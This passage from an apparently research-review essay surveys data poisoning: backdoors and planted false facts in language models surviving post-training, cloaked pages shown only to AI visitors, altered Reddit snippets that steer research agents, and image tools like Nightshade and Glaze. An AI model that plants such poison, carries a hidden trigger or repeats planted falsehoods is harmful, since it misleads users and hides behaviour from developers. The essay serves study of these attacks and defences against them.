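| Repeat the text of the prompt | Yes | Models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Prefer a chosen product or a false answer | No | A consistent bias towards the chosen answer |

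The gibberish backdoor also persisted at a poison rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens. The attempt to make models comply with harmful requests probably failed because post-training directly taught them to refuse such requests.

The last row matters most for false facts because it shows that planted falsehoods can survive post-training even when true text contradicts them. The researchers used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For the factual ones, the poison always favoured the wrong answer. The bias also appeared with new wordings of the questions. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model said after post-training that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

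But the models were trained on a great deal of poison. Divided evenly, 0.1% of the corpus comes to about a million tokens for each of the 100 comparisons. The researchers had written only 40 training conversations per comparison, so each short conversation must have appeared hundreds of times. They tested lower poison rates only for gibberish. A website owner who changes one date supplies far less text, and does so in an ordinary article rather than a conversation between a user and an assistant.

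Zhang, Rando and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, even if most of the original effect was gone.

### Brand preferences before and after tuning

The 2026 training runs by Graf and colleagues show how much of a poisoning effect can disappear. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing planted comments that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. Each model learned one of these preferences. They wrote 60 question-and-answer pairs per preference, using 40 as poison and keeping 20 for testing.

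The tests compared the probability of an answer favouring the planted brand with that of the same answer with the brand names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference. Each model was tested after pretraining and again after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example requests and answers). The next table gives the average shift of the 1.3-billion-parameter models from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

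| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | about 0.5 million | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 0.01% | about 5 million | 18.7 | 3.3 | 18% |
| 0.1% | about 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Using 100 times as much poison added less than eight points to the shift after pretraining and almost nothing to what remained after tuning. Even the smallest amount, half a million tokens, would be hard to plant. If comments average 50 tokens, that is about 10,000 comments. At the inclusion rate estimated in the previous section, an attacker would have to try about eight million pages to place that many.

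The models trained on roughly 40 tokens per parameter, so readers can compare models that trained on similar amounts of poison at very different poison rates.

| Poisoned tokens | Higher poison rate | Lower poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65M model at 0.01%: 9.5 points | 709M model at 0.001%: 11.1 points |
| About 3 million | 65M model at 0.1%: 18.6 points | 709M model at 0.01%: 17.6 points |
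| 5–6 million | 150M model at 0.1%: 20.1 points | 1.3B model at 0.01%: 18.7 points |

In each row, the poison rates differ by a factor of ten, but the shifts after pretraining are similar. The amount of poison therefore predicts the shift better than its share of the training data does, even though these preferences have no trigger. This is evidence against the simple rule that backdoors depend on amount and everything else depends on share.

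One likely reason is that the web has no settled answer to whether Citroen is better than Renault. The clean models scored close to 50%, so the poison didn't have to overcome a strong existing preference. Larger models may also learn more from each poisoned example, which would offset the extra clean text. Neither explanation implies that a fixed number of false pages could change the date a model gives for a famous event.

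### Does the tuning erase the poison?

The format of the comments affected how much of the shift remained after instruction tuning. Some looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant, some began their lines with "Q" and "A", and others had no labels. At 1.3 billion parameters and a poison rate of 0.1%, the shift fell from 18.2 points after pretraining to -0.3 after instruction tuning for unlabelled comments, and from 19.3 to 2.2 for those labelled "Q" and "A". Ordinary web text looks more like the unlabelled comments, so the drop to -0.3 is discouraging for most poisoners.

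Part of the fall may come from a change in question format. Graf and colleagues questioned each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, but the tuned models in a standard chat format. The tuned models might therefore still show the preference if someone wrote the question as a web comment. But most people use chatbots in a chat format, so the remaining effect on users would be small.

Results on whether later training removes backdoors are mixed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the model that switched to German on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but they taught the model not to answer in German. Further pretraining on clean text also weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

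The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted with ordinary prose hardly weakened. In their largest model, the version triggered by a file path worked on 92.0% of test requests after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A request counted if any of 32 tries succeeded. The backdoor had been much weaker straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the tests' chat format, so post-training can expose a planted behaviour as well as weaken one.

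Plain prose did best in this experiment, but unlabelled comments did worst in Graf and colleagues' larger models. The variety of the text may explain the difference, since Hu and colleagues generated their prose from 10,000 topics and 50 styles, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short answers. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents make a model better at applying a false fact. Hu and colleagues' trigger had no competing text, so their result is weak evidence that a false date would survive.

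### Would a flipped fact fade as well?

A brand preference may be unusually easy to weaken in post-training. Developers often want assistants to compare products evenly, and a model can learn that habit from examples about other products. No similar habit would correct a false opening date for a local bridge, and post-training that never mentions the bridge doesn't directly train the model to change the date.

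Post-training could still weaken a false date indirectly. Every round of training changes a model's weights, and any true text about the bridge would make the model more likely to give the correct date. Developers are much more likely to include true text about a famous bridge than an obscure one, so a false fact about an obscure subject would probably last longer, if the model learned it at all.

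The factual comparisons by Zhang, Rando and colleagues are the best evidence that false answers can survive later training, but they used a lot of poison, and it looked like chat. Graf and colleagues tested unlabelled comments, which are closer to ordinary web pages, but those comments expressed opinions rather than factual claims. Neither study put a flipped fact in an ordinary article, included a realistic amount of true text on the same subject, and tracked the effect through pretraining and post-training. A researcher could do this by giving matched models different numbers of false pages and testing them after each stage.

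### Larger models

Size affected each kind of poison differently.

| Experiment | Model sizes | Effect of increasing size |
|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues, brand preferences at 0.1% | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Share of the shift left after tuning fell from 40% to 14% |
| Hu and colleagues, file-path trigger after post-training | 0.6 to 4 billion | Success rose from 13.1% to 92.7% |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues, four kinds of poison | 0.6 to 7 billion | Prompt leaking grew; no clear pattern for the others |
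| Souly and colleagues, gibberish before post-training | 0.6 to 13 billion | Little change |

Only the first experiment isolates an untriggered preference and measures how much of it tuning removed. The trend is encouraging for developers but not smooth. The 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9 points of its shift, less than the 1.3-billion-parameter model did, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The researchers also used the same tuning recipe at every size, and it may have suited the larger models better.

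Extending the trend to commercial models would be a guess, because they are far larger and their post-training usually includes preference training and reinforcement learning, which Graf and colleagues left out. Many developers also add a stage of training on carefully selected text between pretraining and post-training. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well poison survives this stage. That text could strengthen true facts, but only if it covers the poisoned subject.

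## False pages that chatbots repeat from live search

In the examples people most often cite as proof that text poisoning works, someone publishes a false page and a chatbot soon repeats it. None of these examples involves a training experiment, and in nearly all of them the chatbot appears to have fetched the page or read it in search results.

### A hot-dog contest that never happened

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, based on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Schneier (2026) introduced the story in *Poisoning AI Training Data* with the words "All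 it takes to poison AI training data is to create a website".

The speed of the result suggests that the chatbots retrieved the page from live search, because training a large model takes weeks or months. After some chatbots noted that the article might be a joke, Germain added that it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. Corrections spread just as quickly. Less than four hours after Schneier's post appeared, a reader posted an answer from the chatbot Grok that called the article deliberately fake and listed Schneier's post among the coverage.

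Germain chose a striking subject to attract attention. It was also easy to dominate, because search interest in it was a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a second hoax about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for it on the spot, Google's AI Overview returned an answer praising a "Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland".

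Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself on top, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. Germain thinks this was because several pages now mentioned his claim, including a BBC article that called it false. When he first made the claim, there was no existing story to compete with.

### The paperweight company

Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, invented a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei, a name that had returned no results on Google. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking what AI products say about brands. He made a website for Xarumei and then asked eight AI products 56 questions. Many of the questions assumed something false, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

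Next, Makosiewicz added an official FAQ that denied various rumours, and planted three false stories that contradicted it and one another. One was a glossy blog post and another was a Reddit thread by a supposed insider. The third, on the publishing site Medium, posed as an investigation. It debunked some obvious lies, then gave the company a false founder and a warehouse in Portland. He then asked the same 56 questions again.

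| Product | Before the false stories | After the false stories |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 | Got 53–54 of 56 questions right | Cited the FAQ in 84% of answers |
| Gemini and Google's AI Mode | Often refused to treat the company as real | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories |
| Perplexity | Failed about 40% of questions | Repeated false founders and figures |
| Grok | Mixed correct answers with inventions | Repeated false founders and figures |
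| Copilot | Invented answers to leading questions | Blended all three stories |
| Claude | Said the company did not exist | Still said so |

Gemini and Perplexity repeated the planted claims in about 37–39% of their answers, and the two ChatGPT models did so in less than 7%. Gemini first answered that the company might not exist and later named its founder, a change that new search results explain much better than new training would. Claude avoided repeating the claims only because it never found any of the pages, including the official site.

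Perplexity confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi in the first round, before Makosiewicz had planted anything, so a false answer does not always come from a false page.

Makosiewicz concludes that "the most detailed story wins". The FAQ said the company did not publish sales figures, while a planted story gave exact ones. But the sources differed in detail, style and website, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The two ChatGPT models also usually relied on the less detailed FAQ. His advice to publish detailed official pages and monitor brand mentions is sensible, but it also benefits his employer, which sells monitoring.

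### A different page for AI visitors

Both hoaxes used pages that anyone could read, but SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) tested cloaking. SPLX, which sells security testing for AI systems, built a website for an invented designer named Zerphina Quortane. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while visitors that identified themselves as an AI product received a page calling her a "Notorious Product Saboteur". Atlas, ChatGPT and Perplexity repeated the hostile version, and SPLX does not report any product that resisted.

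SPLX also had Atlas score five invented job candidates. The server showed every visitor the same CVs for four of them, but it sent AI visitors an inflated version of the fifth, Natalie Carter's. She scored 88 out of 100 and came first. When SPLX gave the model the CVs that people saw, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores did not change.

A human recruiter would probably also have preferred the inflated CV. The page contained no prompt injection of the kind found on live websites, so the weakness was that nobody compared the two versions. SPLX doesn't say how many times it ran either test. Its server relied on visitors sending their real names, which several chatbots' scrapers in the canary-token study did not do. SPLX attributes the problem to "direct retrieval", so it doesn't present the tests as evidence about training.

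### Thirteen words on Reddit

An attacker doesn't need their own website if chatbots read pages that anyone can edit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied systems that run many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers work at Cornell Tech and had funding from Amazon and Google, among others. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

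For each topic, they chose the user-written page that the agent's searches returned most often, usually a Reddit thread. They then edited the short extract shown with that page in the search results, adding about 13 words to promote something invented, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. They did this inside their own software and posted nothing online.

The attack worked only if a search returned the altered page and the agent then used it:

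$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{returned}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{returned})$$

| Agent | Altered extract returned | Report mentioned the invention, if returned | Report mentioned it, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cited the attacker's text. In the detailed results, that range covers only cases where a search had returned the altered page, and it counts reports that mentioned the fabrication. Across all questions, the rate was 22–37%.

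The attack's success varied by topic. STORM recommended an invented roadside-assistance service every time it received the altered text, but never recommended an invented cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, no agent received the altered text, because their searches rarely returned the same user-written page twice. In a later test with 460 questions about mostly unapproved supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of reports.

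404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* presents the study as being about the agents behind "tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search". The researchers only counted which sources the two companies' research agents cited. They did not attack the companies' products, because that would have meant posting false text on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's agent therefore looks much less exposed, though it may read pages it doesn't cite.

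The simulation also assumed that moderators would leave the comment up and that a search engine would index it and show the added words in its extract. Reddit told 404 Media that it has sophisticated systems for detecting such manipulation. Moderators of supplement forums have reported real attempts at it.

### The Pravda network

The hoaxes were small, and their creators admitted to them. The Pravda network is a much larger case, and researchers disagree about its effect. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Their March 2025 audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

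According to the full text in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false claims in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and in an attempt to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it came with a warning to be cautious.

Only 56 answers linked to the network's articles, and some of those debunked the claim. Since 33.55% of 450 is 151, at least

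$$151 - 56 = 95$$

of the answers that repeated a claim had no link to the network. Those chatbots may have found the claim elsewhere, since the network republishes other outlets' stories. They may also have learned it in training or simply gone along with a loaded question. The audit can't tell these apart. Where there was a link, the dates sometimes settle the matter. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 in an audit that NewsGuard published two weeks later, which leaves no realistic time for training.

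*LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. In the paper's own audit, only 5% of answers supported a false claim. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 34 answers, but only four of those used the links to support a false claim, and none of the 34 came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. The researchers blame "data voids", a shortage of reliable text on obscure subjects.

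This audit used only 13 prompts, repeated across four chatbots and two countries, so its answers cover few subjects. Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also both explain the results, because a propagandist can find or invent subjects that nobody else covers and publish on them first.

Later audits mostly support the view that the 33% figure overstated the problem. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, and that when they do present it, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro say earlier audits asked too few questions. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test involving NewsGuard and NPR in which chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above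 search results did worse.

Results still depend heavily on which claims and models are tested. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 lurid claims from a fake Russian human-rights group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the models endorsed the claims or treated them as legitimate in 16.6% of answers and rejected them in 52%. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT.

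### Obscure subjects and exact details

The successful hoaxes supplied precise details about subjects on which search engines could find little else. By contrast, Germain expects chatbots to be reliable about Plato's main ideas because a million sources agree on them. Shopping scams fit the pattern too. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that smaller brands seemed most exposed in a study by the company Podqi, which found risky shops in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

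Publishing a correction sometimes helps. When a writer at the University of Technology Sydney retried two of NewsGuard's prompts, ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). But when the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) tested claims they had written about, several models gave misinformation both before and after the fact-checks appeared.

News sites' bans on AI crawlers can leave gaps in live search as well as in training data. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 40–50% of reputable news sites barred ChatGPT-User, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. When the bot follows these bans, the chatbot has fewer accurate pages to compare with a false one.

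### Telling fetching from learning

Deleting the false page can help show whether a chatbot found the claim through live search. If the chatbot soon stops repeating the claim, it was almost certainly relying on retrieval, because deleting a page doesn't change a model's weights. If the claim persists, the test is inconclusive, because a search engine may have kept a copy of the page, as probably happened in the canary-token study, or other people may have repeated the claim. Deleting Germain's article now would prove little, since many news reports describe it.

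A search engine can remove the page from its results, which has the same effect as deleting it. Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google added this wording on 15 May 2026 and that it clarified existing rules.

To prove that training was responsible, a researcher would need to show that the page was available before the model's training data ended, that the model gives the false detail with web access switched off, and that an otherwise identical model trained without the page does not. Nobody has published that comparison for any of the cases above.

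The nearest evidence comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without post-training whose training data ends in December 2023. Given the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. This is strong evidence that the model saw the text in training, though the text may have come from a copy on another site.

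Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian propaganda site, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Pravda's pages remain untested. The archive had 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, most of them too recent to be in this model's training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) raises the possibility that Pravda's claims reach models indirectly, because Wikipedia articles cite the network and developers train on Wikipedia.

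Testing Pravda's influence would take a base model with more recent training data. The researchers would have to ask it ordinary questions as well as give it opening lines, because a model can recite an article from memory and still reject its claims when asked about them.

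## Why text poisoning is called less mature than image poisoning

Text poisoning looks immature next to Nightshade, the best-known tool for poisoning pictures, because Nightshade came with several training experiments and the famous cases of false web pages came with none. Artists use Nightshade to alter their pictures so that an image generator learns the wrong thing from them, and Bailey wanted an equivalent for text. Whether text poisoning really is less mature depends on whether the comparison covers tools that an owner can install, research on how attacks work, or proof of harm to a model that people pay to use.

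### A dog with the features of a cat

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from pictures paired with captions, mostly from the web. The crudest way to poison one is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tried this first in *Nightshade*. After training on new data that included 1,000 mismatched pairs, three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), drew the wrong thing more than 90% of the time. But mismatched captions are easy to catch. A program that scores how well captions fit pictures found 89% of these pairs while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones.

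Nightshade leaves the caption true. To a person, the picture still shows a dog, but small changes to the pixels give it the features of a cat inside the model. The program first picks captions that are strongly about dogs. It then has an image generator draw a typical cat, which serves as an anchor. Finally, it takes a real photograph of a dog and adjusts the pixels until the model's feature extractor, the part that turns a picture into a list of numbers, gives nearly the same numbers for the dog as for the anchor. If $x$ is the dog picture, $\delta$ the change to it, $x^a$ the anchor, $F$ the feature extractor and $D$ a measure of distance, the program solves

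$$\min_{\delta} D\big(F(x+\delta),\, F(x^a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert < p$$

where $p$ limits how different the altered picture may look to a person. A model that trains on enough of these pictures links the word "dog" to the features of a cat.

After SDXL trained on 100 Nightshade pictures of one concept, an automatic classifier judged 85% of its images of that concept wrong. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled related words such as "puppy" and "husky". The error rate was 76% for the closest concepts and 5% for distant ones, which is within the normal error rate of a clean model. The caption check caught only 47% of the Nightshade pictures. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one reduced the attack's success by less than 6%, because the captioning program often still labeled poisoned dog pictures as dogs.

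Artists don't know which model will train on their work, so it also matters that the poison works across models. With 200 poisoned samples, images made using one model's feature extractor still corrupted the other models at least 72% of the time.

### Why fewer than 100 pictures can be enough

Image generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small share show any particular thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, only about 0.1% of the captions mention dogs, and more than 92% of the nouns appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures each. Shan and colleagues call this "concept sparsity". To corrupt what a generator learns about dogs, the poison has to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs, not the whole dataset, just as the false articles in the medical experiment competed only with other text about vaccines.

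Each Nightshade picture also has more effect on a model than a clean one. Real photographs of dogs vary so much that they push the model's weights in partly conflicting directions, while the poisoned ones all push towards the same typical cat. In a model trained from scratch, one poisoned picture for about every 50 clean ones related to a concept was enough to corrupt that concept. False text has not shown this advantage. In Krestnikov's experiments on mathematics problems, a consistent false solution had about as much effect as a correct one.

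The figure of fewer than 100 pictures for SDXL needs some care, though. The researchers took the finished model and updated it on 100,000 new pictures. If dogs are as common in those as in LAION-Aesthetic, the update contained about 100 clean dogs, so 100 poisoned ones would have been half of all the dogs in it. The amount of poison needed also rose in proportion to the amount of clean data. The existing models had learned each concept from about 986,000 related pictures on average. If the 2% figure held at that scale, poisoning one concept in a model trained from scratch would take

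$$0.02 \times 986{,}000 \approx 20{,}000$$

pictures. That is a large extrapolation, but it suggests that the famous number describes a small update better than a new model.

Ruining a whole image generator's output takes far more poisoned pictures. SDXL's pictures became worse than those of a 2017 model when the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each. These 25,000 poisoned pictures were used alongside 100,000 clean ones, so they made up a fifth of the total.

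### Glaze hides a style

Glaze, from the same University of Chicago laboratory, is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. A copyist can fine-tune a finished generator on 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* explains that Glaze masks the style, so that a model might interpret bubbly cartoons as something closer to Picasso's cubism. Glaze works best if most of the copyist's training pictures are protected, and it isn't designed to change the generator that everyone else uses. When Shan and colleagues used Glaze's method to poison a general model, they needed 800 pictures, almost as many as with swapped captions.

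The magazine interviewed Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who runs each picture through Nightshade and then Glaze before posting it. Processing one picture can take hours, and Zakuga sometimes notices the changes the programs make. Neither program helps with pictures that a crawler has already collected.

### The case that text lags behind

A pixel can become slightly brighter without anyone noticing, but any change to a letter turns it into a different character. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) identifies this as the special difficulty of text, since a method has to disrupt a model's learning while people can still read the result. Some methods can avoid this difficulty by giving crawlers different characters from the ones readers see. Invisible characters, hidden styling and ShieldFont's decoy words all change a page's code without changing what appears on screen. A crawler can defeat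 them by collecting the text as it is displayed.

Images also come with separate captions, so a poisoner can pair an image with the wrong caption, whereas pretraining text has no separate label. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the earlier words in every sentence act as a label for the later ones. Following "The bridge opened in" with a false year is like putting the wrong picture with a caption.

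Developers can also remove some text poison automatically, because only a limited number of characters are invisible and a program can delete them all. This works only on poison made of odd characters, so it would not remove a false date written in ordinary digits.

A more serious difference is the effect on readers. A poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people visiting an artist's website, but a sentence that gives the wrong year misleads anyone who reads it. Showing the false text only to crawlers, known as cloaking, would solve this if servers could reliably recognise them, but some crawlers pass for ordinary browsers. A writer who publishes false facts therefore has to accept either that some people will read them or that some crawlers won't.

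Facts also appear on many sites, while an artist's style appears mainly in that artist's own work, so Glaze probably has an easier task than fact-flipping. But this difference doesn't apply to images and text in general. Nightshade's poisoned dog pictures compete with everyone else's dog pictures, and a novelist's prose is as distinctive as a painter's style. An obscure date may have less competing data than dog pictures or a distinctive style.

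Finally, nobody appears to have trained a model on the output of the text tools that site owners use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their only evidence of effects on models comes from other people's published attacks. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't show that these tools work, because that attack relies on a repeated trigger and the tools don't use one. The lack of direct evidence is a valid reason to call text poisoning less mature, and a laboratory could test the tools with an ordinary training experiment.

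### Nightshade is far better known

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often Reddit users named each tool in posts from November 2022 to June 2026 that described some action against AI.

| Tool | Works on | Released | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | Pictures | January 2024 | 465 |
| Glaze | Pictures | March 2023 | 446 |
| Poison Fountain | Text and code | December 2025 | 64 |
| Miasma | Text and code | March 2026 | 9 |
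| Nepenthes | Text | January 2025 | 8 |
| Iocaine | Text | January 2025 | 3 |

Nightshade had seven times as many mentions as Poison Fountain, but it had been available for about 29 months and Poison Fountain for about six. Nightshade therefore averaged roughly 16 mentions a month and Poison Fountain 11. These rates are also skewed in both directions, because several of the 25 communities are about AI art, which favours the image tools, and another exists only to discuss Poison Fountain, which favours that service. Nepenthes is better evidence that text tools attract little interest, since it had eight mentions in 17 months.

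Most posts about these tools only discuss them, which doesn't show that anyone has installed them. In communities opposed to AI, 31% of the posts about image protection, poisoning and tarpits urged people to use a tool, and 7.5% explained how to use one. Almost all of those posts were about images.

Download counts also suggest that image poisoning is more mature. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and by June 2025 the total for Glaze and Nightshade had reached almost nine million, according to the University of Cambridge. But a download doesn't show that anyone posted an altered picture or that a company trained on it.

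### Protecting text without a falsehood

Some researchers have tried to do for writers what Glaze does for artists, by making their work less useful to a model without telling readers anything false. In *ExpShield*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a model from memorising one particular text without making the model worse at anything else.

ExpShield relies on the finding that models memorise a text mainly through its least predictable words. It finds these words with a small public model and disrupts them by adding either extra words that the page's styling hides or invisible characters. An invisible character in the middle of "language" turns one token into four, so the model never trains on the word as people will type it.

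To measure memorisation, the researchers used an attack that guesses whether a text was in the training data. They scored it by its AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{a training text scores higher than a text the model never saw})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ExpShield reduced the AUC from 0.95 to 0.55 against a small GPT-2 model rigged by the researchers to leak its training data, and from 0.99 to 0.63 against a model with seven billion parameters. Both results required inserting as many tokens as the original text contained. When the number of inserted tokens was 40% of the original count, the larger model's AUC was still 0.75.

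ExpShield assumes that the developer doesn't remove the insertions. Liu and colleagues argue that removing them perfectly would be laborious, because a program would have to check every token of a huge corpus. But developers already process every page in their corpora, so they could remove invisible characters without much extra work. The researchers themselves recommend that AI companies filter such characters out of user input and chatbot output, and a company could run the same filter on its training data. Hidden words written in ordinary letters would be harder to separate from the real text.

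Other researchers want to make the model perform worse. "Unlearnable" data, an idea that began with images, contains a shortcut that a model learns instead of the real task, so the model does well on the altered training examples and badly on new ones. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) applies this idea to text with RegText, which adds rare words that happen to go with the right answers.

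According to Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, most earlier work of this kind was for models that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. A chatbot has no fixed list of categories to exploit. TextCloak therefore trains a language model to rewrite the questions or instructions in a set of examples while leaving the answers unchanged. For each attempt, it fine-tunes a test model on the rewritten examples and another on the originals, and measures how much worse the first one does on clean questions:

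$$S = \text{error after rewritten examples} - \text{error after original examples}$$

The rewriting model gets a higher reward for a larger $S$ and a penalty if the new wording changes the original meaning too much or reads unnaturally. Zhao and colleagues report that the method consistently impaired fine-tuning across six datasets and nine language models.

TextCloak is the closest thing in text to Nightshade's optimisation, because its fluent rewrites contain nothing for a character filter to remove, but it is still far from a tool for bloggers. It protects a complete set of questions and answers, controlled by one owner, against someone who fine-tunes a model on it. An essay on a website would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, a case the experiments did not test.

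*Out of Sight* (Wang, 2026) targets AI agents instead. Agents that read many long pages often summarise them before continuing, and Wang's method, CAPE, spoils the summary by adding invisible characters to the text. It caused up to 75.8% more information loss than the best earlier method. In tests with GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant) and LangGraph (a system for building agents), it reduced accuracy on later tasks by up to 59.7%. CAPE works while the agent reads, so it protects against retrieval but not training. It also assumes that the agent doesn't clean the page before summarising it.

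### Image protections come off

The image protections that these text methods imitate are themselves unreliable. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. The researchers fine-tuned one model on protected pictures and another on unprotected ones, then asked people which model's imitations were better. People would prefer the model trained on protected pictures about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

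For Glaze, the figure was 30% even when the researchers made no attempt to defeat it. Glaze's own tests had implied at most 10%, and the researchers had only switched to a different standard fine-tuning program. After some simple image processing, the median figure was above 40% for all three tools. The judges were online workers; most artists declined to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might have noticed more differences, although the customers they fear losing are often not artists either.

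Glaze's developers responded with a version that resists these particular methods, but it can't help pictures already online. An artist has to choose a protection before posting, and anyone who downloads the picture can wait for a better way to remove it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) adds that ordinary editing tools may undo a protection by accident.

Nightshade has a similar problem. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used public examples of protected pictures to train a program to recognise and subtract the alterations. It detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and removed the poison. Removal has since become easier. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that general image-editing models could remove six kinds of protection without special preparation, and that more capable models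 did it better. The researchers also tried to design a protection that would withstand this attack, but failed.

Shawn Shan, who led the work on Nightshade, told Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that artists also win if a company detects the poisoned pictures and throws them away, because it then doesn't train on them. That is true if the company discards the pictures, but if it can remove the poison, it can train on them, and the artists neither keep their work out of training nor damage the model.

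A flipped fact is harder to clean than a poisoned image. A Nightshade picture of a dog still contains the dog, so a person can see it and a program can recover it. If a page falsely says that a bridge opened in 1951, the true year isn't on the page, so processing can't recover it and the developer has to get it from another source. Human readers are misled for the same reason.

### Research on attacking text

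Academic research on text poisoning has kept up with research on image poisoning. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reviews attacks with triggers made from characters, words, sentences, grammar or writing style. It also covers attacks with no trigger in the poisoned examples and attacks on several stages of post-training. Its own experiments changed how a reasoning model explained aromaticity, a concept in chemistry. The benchmark *PoisonForge*, by Sun and colleagues, lets researchers vary one property of the poison at a time, such as the length of the poisoned text.

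*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes poisoning attacks on image generators as mostly limited to fine-tuning. Shan and colleagues did train one generator from scratch, on a million pictures, and said that no earlier poisoning study of image generators had done so. Researchers who work on text, by contrast, have trained dozens of poisoned models from scratch, with up to 13 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues linked such training to the chance that a planted comment survives cleaning. Halder and colleagues measured the damage from gibberish and unexpected language switches at several points during training, and found that a model's sensitivity depended on both its size and how far its training had progressed.

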